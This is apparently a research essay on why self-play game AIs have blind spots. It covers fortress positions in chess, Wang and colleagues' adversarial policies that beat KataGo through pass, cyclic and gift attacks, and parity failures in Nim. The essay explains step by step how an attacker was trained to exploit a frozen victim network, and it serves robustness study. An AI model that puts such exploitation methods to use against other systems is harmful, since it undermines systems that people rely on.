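Search is the best-documented protection against blind spots. It adds 1,000 Elo points to AlphaZero and also helps on positions chosen to be difficult. On one set of such positions, Stockfish 15 solved 42% with two minutes a move and 57% with twenty. Stockfish 18, released earlier in 2026, can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware.

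Search plausibly works so well because most chess errors can be refuted within a few moves, for example by winning a piece or forcing checkmate. The search can then find the refutation even if the network misjudged the original position. None of these studies measured how many errors are of this kind, so this is a conjecture.

Draws may also limit the damage. In the 2024–25 TCEC final, according to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Stockfish for a while evaluated an endgame with a queen against a rook as a win. The position was a fortress, an arrangement that the side with more material can't break down. The mistake didn't lose Stockfish the game, because a player who wrongly expects to win a drawn position usually still gets the draw.

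Draws are easy to count, but their protective effect is again a conjecture. They also have a drawback, because if an error rarely changes the result, self-play provides little signal for correcting it, and a clever opponent may be able to exploit it. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until the engine played too aggressively for a win. Zahavy and colleagues note that such wins became rarer as engines improved.

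### Positions that engines misjudge

Fortresses are difficult because the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for dozens of moves without making progress, so looking a few moves further ahead doesn't reveal the draw. The physicist Roger Penrose composed a well-known example in which White has far fewer pieces but can draw by keeping the king on light squares. When Zahavy and colleagues gave this position to a version of AlphaZero, its value network predicted a win for White and its search predicted a loss.

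They used 53 positions of this general type, which they call the Penrose set, to find out where the difficulty comes from. A position counted as solved if AlphaZero's estimate of the result was close enough to the true result. A version with relatively little training solved 3.6% of them. Another version, which started half of its self-play games from these same positions but wasn't given the solutions, solved 96%.

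That shows AlphaZero can learn these positions, but it was tested on the same ones it had practised. Zahavy and colleagues also did two more informative runs, which tested it on positions left out of training. AlphaZero solved 88% of 17 positions after training on the other 36, with the split chosen at random. It solved only 12% of the held-out positions when they were Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations.

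This is good evidence for the coverage explanation, because the same kind of network learned the positions once they appeared in training. However, training on a puzzle helped with close variations of it but hardly at all with a different family of fortress-like positions. If that is typical, developers would have to know about each kind of gap before they could add examples to fix it.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require knowing the gaps in advance. They trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that shared one network, with an extra input that identified the player. Nine of them earned a reward for winning and another for putting their pieces on different squares from their teammates. On each puzzle, every player ran its own search, and one answer was chosen by a simple rule based on the search results.

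| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Team's chosen answer | At least one team member correct | Stockfish 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penrose (53) | 45% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Challenge (15) | 30% | 42% | 53% | 51% |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66% | 78% | 84% | 88% |
| Lichess (560) | 94% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

AlphaZero and the team were fully trained here and searched 100 million positions per puzzle, while Stockfish had 20 minutes a move. Stockfish's score on the Lichess set overstates its strength because Stockfish was also used to check the solutions. The team did better than AlphaZero on every set, although the two had played the same number of training games. It was also about 50 Elo points stronger in matches when the best player for each opening was picked using earlier results.

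But even with ten players, the team left nearly half of the Penrose set unsolved. Variety seems to widen coverage somewhat without guaranteeing that it includes any particular kind of position. Stockfish 18's developers say it evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions, but they give no figures.

### Comparisons with perfect play

Puzzle collections show engines at their worst because people chose the positions to trick them. Endgame tablebases allow a more systematic check. These databases give the correct result of every chess position with only a few pieces left.

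*Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) summarises Haque and colleagues' comparison of Leela with such a database. Leela chose the best move more often with more training or deeper search. Some difficult endgames with just five pieces were still far beyond its strongest network, even with a deep search. In some other positions, the network's first choice was right, but a small search replaced it with a mistake.

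Husna and Müller ran a similar test in Go, using a program that can solve certain endgames exactly. They took 22 puzzles in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. KataGo found a winning move in 58% of them without search and 74% with 100 visits. More search improved the results at first and then made them worse, up to the limit of 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, nearly all the visits eventually went to a losing move. KataGo also played complete endgames against the solver from an easier set of won positions, and kept the win in 90.8% of them. A margin of half a point is an unusually strict test, so KataGo would presumably lose few ordinary games through such errors.

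Perfect-play databases have exposed unexpected mistakes by strong programs before. In Awari, an African game in which players sow seeds around a board, experts assumed that the two best programs were almost perfect. When John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game in 2002, they found that the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, which no opponent had been good enough to show.

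These checks measure how often a program errs in positions that someone else chose. They don't show whether an opponent could steer a game into those positions. Engines can also consult tablebases during a game, which removes errors in simple endgames but not earlier ones.

### Nobody is known to have attacked a top chess engine

The direct test would be to train an adversarial policy against Stockfish or Leela, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. No such attack on a top chess engine is well known, and none of the chess studies above attempted one. Those studies test engines on puzzles, against perfect play, or against other engines built to play well in general. An engine could do well on all of these tests and still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

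Chess would probably be harder to attack than Go. An adversary that reaches a fortress the engine misjudges may get only a draw, whereas the trick against KataGo won games outright. Search might also refute many of the adversary's tricks. These are reasons to expect an attack to fail, but actually trying one and seeing it fail would be much stronger evidence. Leela with little or no search would be a sensible first target. If an adversary beat it, researchers could gradually increase the amount of search and see when the trick stopped working.

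### The objection from Go

Go is a serious problem for the spinning-top view, because KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. These real results follow the same pattern as the invented ones in the table with Specialist. Czarnecki and colleagues included Go among the games their hypothesis covers, and they published the hypothesis two years before the first attack on KataGo.

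KataGo may well be too weak for the hypothesis to apply. The hypothesis says that circles disappear near perfect play, and a program may be better than every human and still be well below that level. Husna and Müller's results confirm that KataGo is not perfect. But this explanation makes the hypothesis much less useful, because nobody knows how strong a program must be before circles disappear. It would also weaken the case for chess, where Stockfish is still improving by up to about 45 Elo points with each major release.

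Another reply is that the ranking was meant to hold only between clusters of players. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the best mixture of players from a higher cluster at least breaks even against the best mixture from a lower one, and they state that individual players may be exceptions. But AlphaZero-style training produces a single player, and an attacker needs to beat only that player, so a guarantee about mixtures offers little protection.

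They had also noticed a version of the problem when training a program to beat certain opponents, which can produce a very weak player that happens to beat those opponents. They mention that human players had found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and conclude that circles may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people.

The spinning top model is most convincing for players that are all trying to be strong in general. Among them, a higher rating seems to bring more reliable results, which helps explain why self-play improves so well in chess. The model gives much less reason to expect that a highly rated program is safe from a player trained to find positions the program never learned.

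## Go and the view that blind spots lie where self-play seldom goes

Researchers have attacked strong programs more thoroughly in Go than in any other game, and the attacks have worked. KataGo fails in positions that it almost never reaches in self-play. Go is therefore the main test of the coverage explanation.

### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board.

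A group is alive if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes. An opponent can't fill both eyes at once, so the group always keeps a liberty. A group that can't make two eyes is usually dead, and players normally leave it on the board uncaptured. But if the stones around it have no eyes either and run out of liberties first, the dead group's owner can capture them.

The rules also ban repetition, because otherwise players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. The strictest version, positional superko, bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

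The game ends when both players pass. Each player scores a point for every stone on the board and for every empty point that only that player's stones enclose. Before counting, people agree on which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo trains under many sets of rules. The most common set removes only stones that could not survive even if the opponent stopped defending, and leaves all other stones on the board to be counted.

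### From AlphaGo to KataGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned from self-play alone. Other developers built free programs on the same design, including Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. David Wu's KataGo, released in 2019, overtook both with much less computation, partly because its network also learns to predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game. By 2022, even without search, its network played at about the level of a weak professional.

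### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Adam Gleave and a partly different team introduced this kind of attack in 2020, in *Adversarial Policies*. They attacked simulated humanoids that had learned a two-player contest by self-play. The humanoids performed worse than people would, so they might have been easy to exploit simply because they weren't very good. That objection would not apply to an attack on KataGo.

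Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but could not look inside the network. In games, the attacker could only make legal moves.

1. Start the attacker with random settings and a much smaller network than KataGo's.
2. Have it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, which never learns from the games.
3. Train it only on the positions where it was the attacker's turn, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it.
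4. When it wins often enough, replace the victim with a stronger one.

The attacker looks ahead with a modified tree search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy. An attacker that did this would predict that KataGo would defend against the trap. Wang and colleagues' search therefore draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network. This models KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. Simulating KataGo's full search at every step would have taken far too much computation.

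The gradual increase in difficulty matters because a random player would lose every game to the full KataGo and have little to learn from. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the attacker could start against an early one playing without search. In the longer of two training runs, the attacker progressed to the strongest network of 2022 and then faced increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

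Timbers and colleagues ran into the problem this is meant to solve when they tried a similar method on an AlphaZero-style chess program. Their attacker beat a version from early in the program's training but not later versions. They believe the attacker never found a first exploit to build on.

### The pass attack

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, or about three weeks on a single V100, a graphics chip from 2017.

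The attacker takes one corner of the board, lets KataGo have nearly everything else, and leaves some stray stones in KataGo's area. It then passes, and KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Human players would agree that the stray stones are dead and give KataGo an easy win. Under the computer rules, the stones stay on the board. The empty space around them therefore touches both colours and counts for neither player, so the attacker wins with its one corner.

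Some Go players dismissed this as a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that the rules are part of the network's input, that KataGo had trained on these rules more than on any others, and that they had switched off the optional features for playing under human conventions. KataGo therefore made the mistake under the rules it had trained on most, though just a few dozen visits of search were enough to prevent it.

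KataGo's evaluations were far off. After its last move in each of 250 games, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5%, and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points. In the games it lost by passing, it was one move away from losing by 86 points.

Wang and colleagues suspect that these positions were too different from anything in KataGo's self-play. The attacker's network supports this idea, because it is a small network of the same general type that learned to judge such positions by training on them. Shortly before the end of the game, its typical error in predicting the score was about 2 points, while KataGo's was over 220.

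KataGo's losses to an unskilled opponent also support this view. Its best network from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random. It stopped losing to that script once a hand-written rule kept it from passing early. Copies of KataGo would rarely play this way against each other, so self-play gave the network little training in the right response.

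Timbers and colleagues independently found a similar weakness in their own version of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the published attack won 90% of games when the victim did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits, enough search to make the victim somewhere between a strong professional and slightly superhuman. In the example game that Timbers and colleagues describe, AlphaZero predicts a win until both players pass and the computer counts the opponent's dead stones. Their best guess is that AlphaZero encountered such positions only at the very start of self-play and later forgot what they led to.

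### The cyclic attack

The rule against passing early completely defeated the first attacker, so Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against a version of KataGo with this rule. The new attacker found a flaw in KataGo's judgement of the game itself, and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. About 128 visits are enough for superhuman play. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* estimates that training the new attacker took 10% as much compute as training KataGo, rather than 14%, because it uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

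The attack exploits cyclic groups, which are chains of stones that form a ring. A strong player on Wang and colleagues' team analysed a typical win.

- The attacker plays badly from the start, and KataGo gives itself a chance of winning above 90% before move 10.
- At move 20, the attacker starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, and KataGo's stones gradually surround it.
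- From move 74, the attacker slowly builds a second wall outside KataGo's stones, which join up into a ring around the small group.
- KataGo can still save the ring until move 189. The saving moves are simple enough that someone who had played for a few months might find them, but KataGo plays elsewhere.
- The attacker captures the whole ring and wins.

The ring lies between the small group inside and the wall outside. The simplest defence is to capture the small group, which gives the ring more liberties. KataGo evaluates the small group as dead and the ring as safe, so it does not prioritise this defence. It often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the ring is captured.

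The attacker gives up so much of the board that it either wins or loses heavily. The project page *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight of them, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155 and 231 points. The attack only worked on boards of at least 12×12.

The attacker took a long time to find this strategy. Early in training, it exploited scattered misjudgements with no pattern that people could recognise. About 40% of the way through, it lured KataGo into building big groups with few liberties and surrounded them with stones that KataGo could have captured. It settled on rings about halfway through, but it rarely won when KataGo used 4,096 visits until more than 90% of the training was over.

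### Other programs and human players

The same attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, although it had never trained against either and its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs. These rates are low but remarkable for such a weak player. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the researchers note that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250.

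People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, who won the 15-game series 14 to 1, also beat the same program after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. A professional with a nine-stone head start would beat practically anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero as well when each used 100,000 visits per move.

Other players soon worked out the method from the published games. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player describes getting a KataGo bot to let a large group die but still losing on the rest of the board. A later post reports a win against a bot limited to 50 visits.

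The attacker is a poor Go player. *Human games* shows Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beating it convincingly. When the researchers put it on a public server for a month, it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. It was at a disadvantage in these games because it used KataGo's network to predict people's moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the attacker also did poorly against an early version of KataGo.

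In their analysis of those games, the early KataGo doesn't seem to have understood the trap any better. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. Stronger versions no longer waste moves like that. If the analysis is right, getting better at Go removed a habit that had accidentally given KataGo some protection.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

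Wu thinks that KataGo learned a method of judging groups that works almost everywhere but not on large rings. His description, quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, is roughly that the network starts somewhere in a group and follows the stones in every direction, adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as safe. The network's design may explain why it learned this shortcut, but Wu's argument also depends on what the training games contain.

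There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. In the replies to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reports editing many of the misjudged positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the misjudgement disappeared each time. When Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in a few positions, many versions of KataGo gave completely different evaluations, although the changes barely affected the score or the best move. A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS* notes that KataGo sometimes makes the opposite error and treats a won position with a ring as lost.

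Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Among professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. At that rate, at most about 57,000 of KataGo's 56.6 million training games would have contained such a ring. Many of those games would not have exposed the faulty method, because the ring would have survived anyway and the method would have given the right answer.

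The examples also have to cover a huge variety of situations. A ring may be large or small, and it may or may not have an eye. The group inside may be dead, alive or undecided. The ring may be in a race for liberties with the stones inside it, outside it or both, and a difference of one liberty can reverse the result. Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but self-play produces them in nearly every game. Wu thinks too little of what the network learns from those fights carries over to rings, so it would have to learn rings almost separately, from a tiny fraction of the games.

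If rarity is the problem, adding rings to the training games should help. In December 2022, Wu had about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions with rings already on the board, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. He had picked many of the positions by hand to show the same group with different numbers of liberties. Within two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving.

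This is the most direct evidence for the coverage explanation, because the network improved after training on more examples. But coverage may not have been the only problem, since some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others, and later attackers still found rings that worked.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a different blind spot in a KataGo network from December 2023, when KataGo had been training on rings for a year. Their attacker won 91% of games against this network at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo. They call the strategy the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

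It depends on the ban on repetition. Suppose that KataGo has a single stone inside the attacker's area.

1. KataGo adds a second stone next to it, and the two stones together have one liberty left.
2. The attacker fills that liberty and captures both.
3. KataGo could now capture the attacker's new stone by playing where its original stone had been. But the board would then look exactly as it did before step 1, so positional superko forbids the move.
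4. The attacker uses the extra turn to complete a second eye, and a group that had been dead is now alive.

Some rule sets use a milder version of superko, which bans repeating a position only if the same player is to move. KataGo was to move before step 1, but the attacker would be to move after the recapture, so the milder version would allow the recapture. The exact wording of a rule that almost never matters can therefore decide who wins. But the gift gains KataGo nothing under either version.

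The project page *Positional adversarial training* follows one game in detail. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, when doing so is still harmless, and repeats this several times. At move 263 the attacker makes an eye at the top of the board, after which offering stones there would revive the attacker's dead group. KataGo makes that mistake at move 344 and is still ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and loses.

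Pelrine managed to copy the attack when KataGo used only one visit per move, but not at 256 or 512 visits. He could still set up the right shapes, but KataGo no longer offered the stones. He and his colleagues suspect that KataGo also has to rate offering them about as highly as moves elsewhere on the board, and that this balance is hard for a person to get right.

Wu explains the gift attack in much the same way as the cyclic one. The shape is fairly common in real games, but the moves usually come in an order that makes it harmless. In more than 99.9% of positions, the version of superko in force makes no difference. When Wu changed the version in gift-attack positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though KataGo trains under several versions and has an input that marks the moves superko forbids. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless and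 never learned the exception.

If so, coverage must mean more than how often a shape appears on the board. This shape appeared many times in KataGo's training, but rarely with the order of moves and the version of the rule that make it dangerous. Counting familiar-looking positions could therefore make training seem much more complete than it is.

### Rare positions or a single opponent

Tseng and colleagues suggest a different reason why self-play missed the rings. A program that only faces an identical opponent may have little incentive to explore, so it can get stuck misjudging groups because neither copy plays the moves that would expose the error. Pollack and Blair's "mediocre stable states" in backgammon are a similar idea.

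In both accounts, training contained too few rings. Wu attributes this to good play rarely producing them, whereas Tseng and colleagues attribute it to the choice of opponent. Professional games support Wu's explanation, because professionals face many different opponents and still rarely produce large rings. A wider range of opponents who all play normally might therefore not have helped much.

On the other hand, professionals have no reason to aim for rings, because their opponents would simply defend. Against KataGo the trick wins nearly every game, so self-play would have strongly rewarded a copy that discovered it. A shared misjudgement explains why no copy did, whereas rarity alone doesn't. If both copies evaluate a ring as safe, neither will spend much of its search on ways to capture it. The attacker's slow progress also supports this explanation. It could practise on weak victims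 for most of its training, whereas a copy of KataGo trying the same thing in self-play would have lost many games before the trick began to work.

Both causes therefore probably played a part. Several experiments could show how much each one matters.

One experiment would change the opponents but not the starting positions. Researchers could train two programs with the same network and the same number of games, one by ordinary self-play and the other against a varied group that includes players rewarded only for beating it. They would then count the rings in each set of games and train new attackers against both programs. Tseng and colleagues think methods of this kind might discover the cyclic attack unaided and train the program to resist it. If many more rings appeared in the second program's games and it resisted the attackers, training against a single opponent would be the likelier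 cause of the blind spot. If rings stayed rare, that would support Wu's view.

The opposite experiment would keep the identical opponent and make rings common. In the *Ars Technica article about go* thread, a forum member called luigi suggests training KataGo on toroidal Go, where opposite edges of the board are joined and rings are reportedly more frequent. If ordinary self-play on that board taught a network to judge rings correctly, it would show that an identical opponent doesn't prevent this learning as long as the positions come up often enough. Wu's added positions are a rougher version of this test, because he chose them by hand and they covered only some kinds of ring.

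Without any new training, researchers could search KataGo's existing self-play games for rings, sort them by type, and check whether the network makes fewer errors on the more common types. The search would also replace Wu's estimate of 0.1% with a count.

Ladders, however, give reason to doubt that coverage explains every blind spot. A ladder is a sequence in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group while the other extends it diagonally across the board. It is a basic tactic that Go players learn early, so ladders can hardly be rare in self-play. Yet programs that learn only from self-play are known to misjudge them, and KataGo's network has a hand-made input that marks stones an opponent could capture this way. Some patterns may be hard for these networks to learn no matter how often they come up.

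## The view that the network cannot learn some patterns

Ladders in Go suggest that some blind spots come from the neural network rather than from a lack of examples. Networks seem to find it especially hard to learn facts that depend on stones at opposite ends of the board, or on an exact count, where one stone more or less reverses the answer. The safety of a large ring of stones can depend on both.

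AlphaZero and most Go programs after it used convolutional networks. Each layer applies the same calculation at every point on the board, using only that point and its eight neighbours. Information therefore travels one point per layer and needs 18 layers to cross a 19×19 board. Early layers can only compute local features, which later layers combine. This suits most of Go, but David Wu suspects that it also made KataGo more likely to learn a faulty way of counting a ring's liberties.

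In each layer of a transformer, every point can receive information directly from any other point, however far away, and training determines which points are relevant to each other. If convolutions cause blind spots because each one covers only nearby points, transformers should have fewer blind spots.

### Ladders

If the path of a ladder is clear, the fleeing stones reach the edge of the board and die. A single friendly stone on the path, perhaps fifteen points away, usually saves them, so a player must look at the far side of the board to judge the first move correctly.

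In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested two Go networks on ladders. One had ten convolutional blocks, and the other, ResTNet, had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. Both had learned from the same million games between strong human players on the Tygem server.

Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether the fleeing stones would escape. Half of the ladders ended in escape, so if the network had learned nothing about ladders, this output would have been right about half the time by guessing. On 166,500 test ladders, the convolutional network's output was right 59% of the time and ResTNet's 80%. They counted unsure answers as wrong, so the 59% may somewhat understate how much the convolutional network's output improved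 on guessing.

The rarity of ladders can't easily explain the lower score. The researchers collected 1,655,000 ladder positions from these games, or more than one and a half per game, whereas contested rings are very rare. Few of these ladders may run to the finish, because strong players usually abandon a ladder once they see how it will end. But that applies equally to both networks, so the gap between them almost certainly comes from their design.

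### A Go program without convolutions

Researchers can test whether convolutions cause the ring problem by training a network without them. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely through self-play. Earlier Go transformers had learned from games played by people or convolutional programs, and could have picked up those players' mistakes.

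The project page *Vision transformer* estimates that, with a long search of 32,768 visits per move, the new program was about as strong as the best professionals. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after its opponent, Ryan Li, began a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier programs. KataGo had overcome this weakness by training on hand-made positions, which the transformer had never seen. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch and lost.

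Rings were a much bigger problem. The attacker that Wang and colleagues had trained against KataGo won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, without further training. After Tseng and colleagues trained it against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at 65,536 visits.

In one sample game, the transformer used what is normally the simplest defence and captured the group inside its ring at move 255. The attacker played back into the empty space, built another group there, and captured the ring 80 moves later.

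The short reach of convolutions can't explain these losses, because a transformer can compare any two points directly. The program also misjudged rings on 11×11 boards, where all the stones are fairly close together. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause, which is partly why they suspect self-play.

This result doesn't rule out a limitation shared by neural networks in general. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might solve the problem. Depth could plausibly matter because a program has to follow the links between distant stones to tell whether they belong to one chain, and that may take many steps even if each step can cross the whole board. The experiment also kept the training data much the same. If good play rarely produces rings, a transformer that learns from self-play will also train on few of them, so the coverage explanation predicts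 the same failure.

### The same games with a different network

Ju and colleagues instead kept the data the same and changed the network. They took one position from each of 24 games the attacker had played against KataGo, with the ring already on the board. The attacker then played each position 30 times against each of their two networks, or 720 games per network. A network would lose unless it detected the danger and defended correctly.

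| Network | Training games | Attacker | Games lost to the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (Tseng and colleagues) | Its own self-play | Original | 2.5% |
| Transformer (Tseng and colleagues) | Its own self-play | Retrained against it | 78% |
| Convolutional (Ju and colleagues) | Human games | Original, ring already on the board | 70.44% |
| ResTNet (Ju and colleagues) | Human games | Original, ring already on the board | 23.91% |

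The games in the last two rows began with much of the attacker's work already done, so those rows aren't comparable with the first two. But they can be compared with each other, and they are good evidence that a network's design affects how well it judges rings.

These results are much weaker evidence that ResTNet is safe. Ju and colleagues report no attacker trained specifically against it, and the transformer's results show how much difference that can make. They also had each network predict who would own each point at the end of the game, from +1 for Black to −1 for White. ResTNet cut the average squared error on rings from the convolutional network's 2.58 to 1.07, but a network that answered 0 everywhere, meaning that it had no idea, would score 1. The convolutional network was therefore often confidently wrong, and ResTNet was on average no better than a network that always answered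 0.

Because these networks learned from human games, the experiment can't show whether ResTNet would learn to judge rings through self-play. The researchers did use self-play on 9×9 boards, where the best mixture won 60.8% of its games against a set of small KataGo networks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6% and a pure transformer 39.9%. The order of the blocks also mattered, since a mixture that began with a transformer block won only 43.9%. This suggests that the network benefits from working out local patterns first. But these results measure general strength, on a board too small for the attack on KataGo to work.

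The convolutional network trained on human games misjudged rings although it had never played against itself, so the flaw can't depend on playing an identical opponent. If Wu's estimate that under 0.1% of games contain a contested ring holds for these million human games, fewer than 1,000 of them contained one, which fits his explanation.

### KataGo's transformers

KataGo adopted transformers in mid-2026. AI Sensei, a website that uses KataGo to analyse people's games, reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". AI Sensei doesn't mention rings, and there seems to be no public test of how the new networks evaluate them.

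Better reading of ordinary fights may not help much, since Wu thinks little of what a network learns from them carries over to rings. Even if the new networks evaluate rings better, the improvement might come from the ring positions Wu has been adding to KataGo's training since 2022. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would have to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games, then train a new attacker against each.

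### Nim and exact counting

Nim has a short rule for perfect play that mathematicians have known since 1901, whereas nobody can say exactly what rule the network should have learned in Go. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A player can find the best move in Nim by writing each heap's size in binary and checking the parity of each column, meaning whether its count of ones is odd or even. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can win by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the winning move is to reduce the 9 to 2.

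| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 5 (odd) |

The eights, twos and ones columns need to change. Changing those digits of the 9 turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9.

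Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and tested it on a position where taking seven counters wins. Its policy network put 97.4% of its probability on taking eight, which loses because it leaves heaps of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. The opponent can remove the heap of 3, leaving two equal pairs, then copy each move in the other heap of the same pair and take the last counter.

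Search didn't correct the mistake. It tried the winning move only once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than four million. The value network presumably also misjudged the position after that move, since a good evaluation would have led the search to try it more often.

This version of Nim starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and has only 3,840 positions. With seven heaps, the policy network was hardly better than random. The seven-heap starting position has three winning moves, and four million simulations did not identify any of them.

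Parity is difficult to learn because a network usually improves by finding rough clues and refining them, and seeing only part of the input gives no clue to the answer. If the heap of up to 9 counters in the five-heap game is covered, the other four heaps give no information about who is winning, whereas a Go board with one corner covered still gives a good idea of who is ahead.

### How far Nim isolates the network

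Zhou and Riis ran two controls to check that the network caused the failure. First, they replaced it with a lookup table, which stores a separate entry for each position and can't generalise. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network. Second, they changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the same kind of network learned it within ten rounds of training.

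These controls support the network explanation, but they don't rule out the coverage explanation. The changed game is easier in every respect, not only in avoiding parity. The table also generated its own games, and may have explored more widely than the network did. For example, the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 is close to the start of the game, but the trained program would rarely have reached it in self-play because it almost always opens by taking the whole heap of 9.

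The value network's 90% accuracy over all five-heap positions is also hard to interpret, because a network that always answered "win" would do just as well. Exactly 90% of these positions are wins for the player to move, since only one of the ten possible sizes of the last heap makes every column even, whatever the first four heaps contain. The accuracy therefore does not establish Zhou and Riis's inference that values are easier to learn than moves.

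*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024, revised 2026) makes the limit more precise. It proves that a certain class of shallow networks with limited numerical precision can't compute parity for arbitrarily large inputs, so no network in this class can play Nim perfectly on boards of every size if it sees only the current position. The theorem doesn't explain the failure at seven heaps, since a large enough network could handle any fixed size. Riis also stresses that the theorem concerns what a network can represent rather than what it will learn in practice.

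One of the paper's three remedies is to give the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose every column was even before the opponent moved. The opponent has changed one heap, and comparing its old and new sizes reveals which columns are now odd. The network can then make every column even again without adding up the whole board. In a demonstration on Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page, a network given one position stays near chance, while the same kind of network can learn this rule when given two.

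A network's failure to learn parity does not always create a blind spot. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim, and Leela's policy network rated a losing pawn move above the winning move. Leela's search found the winning move after examining three positions. Zhou and Riis also describe a version of Nim with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. A first player who has not learned parity can still win by memorising the opening move, because every later move removes one heap and cannot change the result.

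### Where the fault lies

A network's design affects how many examples it needs to learn a pattern, so a failure to learn one should not be attributed to the network alone or to its training data alone. Ladders are the clearest case of a fault in the network, because they are common in real games and a better design learned much more about them from the same data.

The failures on rings probably come more from the training data than from the network's design. Convolutional networks and transformers both failed when they had seen few rings, and KataGo's predictions improved after Wu added more. But ResTNet's results suggest that design matters too, because a suitable network can learn more from those few examples.

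Researchers could test how much of the problem comes from too few examples and how much from the network itself. They would train several network designs on sets of games with different shares of contested rings, from 0.1% to perhaps 10%, and test each on kinds of ring it had not seen. If the errors kept falling towards zero as the share rose, the main problem would be a shortage of examples. If one design stopped improving while another continued, that would be good evidence that the first design limits what the network can learn.

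## Poker and the view that the training target decides

A program with plenty of examples and a suitable network can still learn the wrong thing. AlphaZero-style training rewards a program only for beating its latest copy. Poker researchers have mostly aimed for a Nash equilibrium and, where they could, measured progress by exploitability rather than by wins. On this view, the best poker programs are hard to trick because researchers trained them to be.

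### Why hidden cards force players to mix

A chess player can safely play the best move in a position every time, but a poker player who always bets with strong cards and never with weak ones reveals how strong their hand is. Good poker players therefore bluff some of the time, and the right frequency depends on more than the current position.

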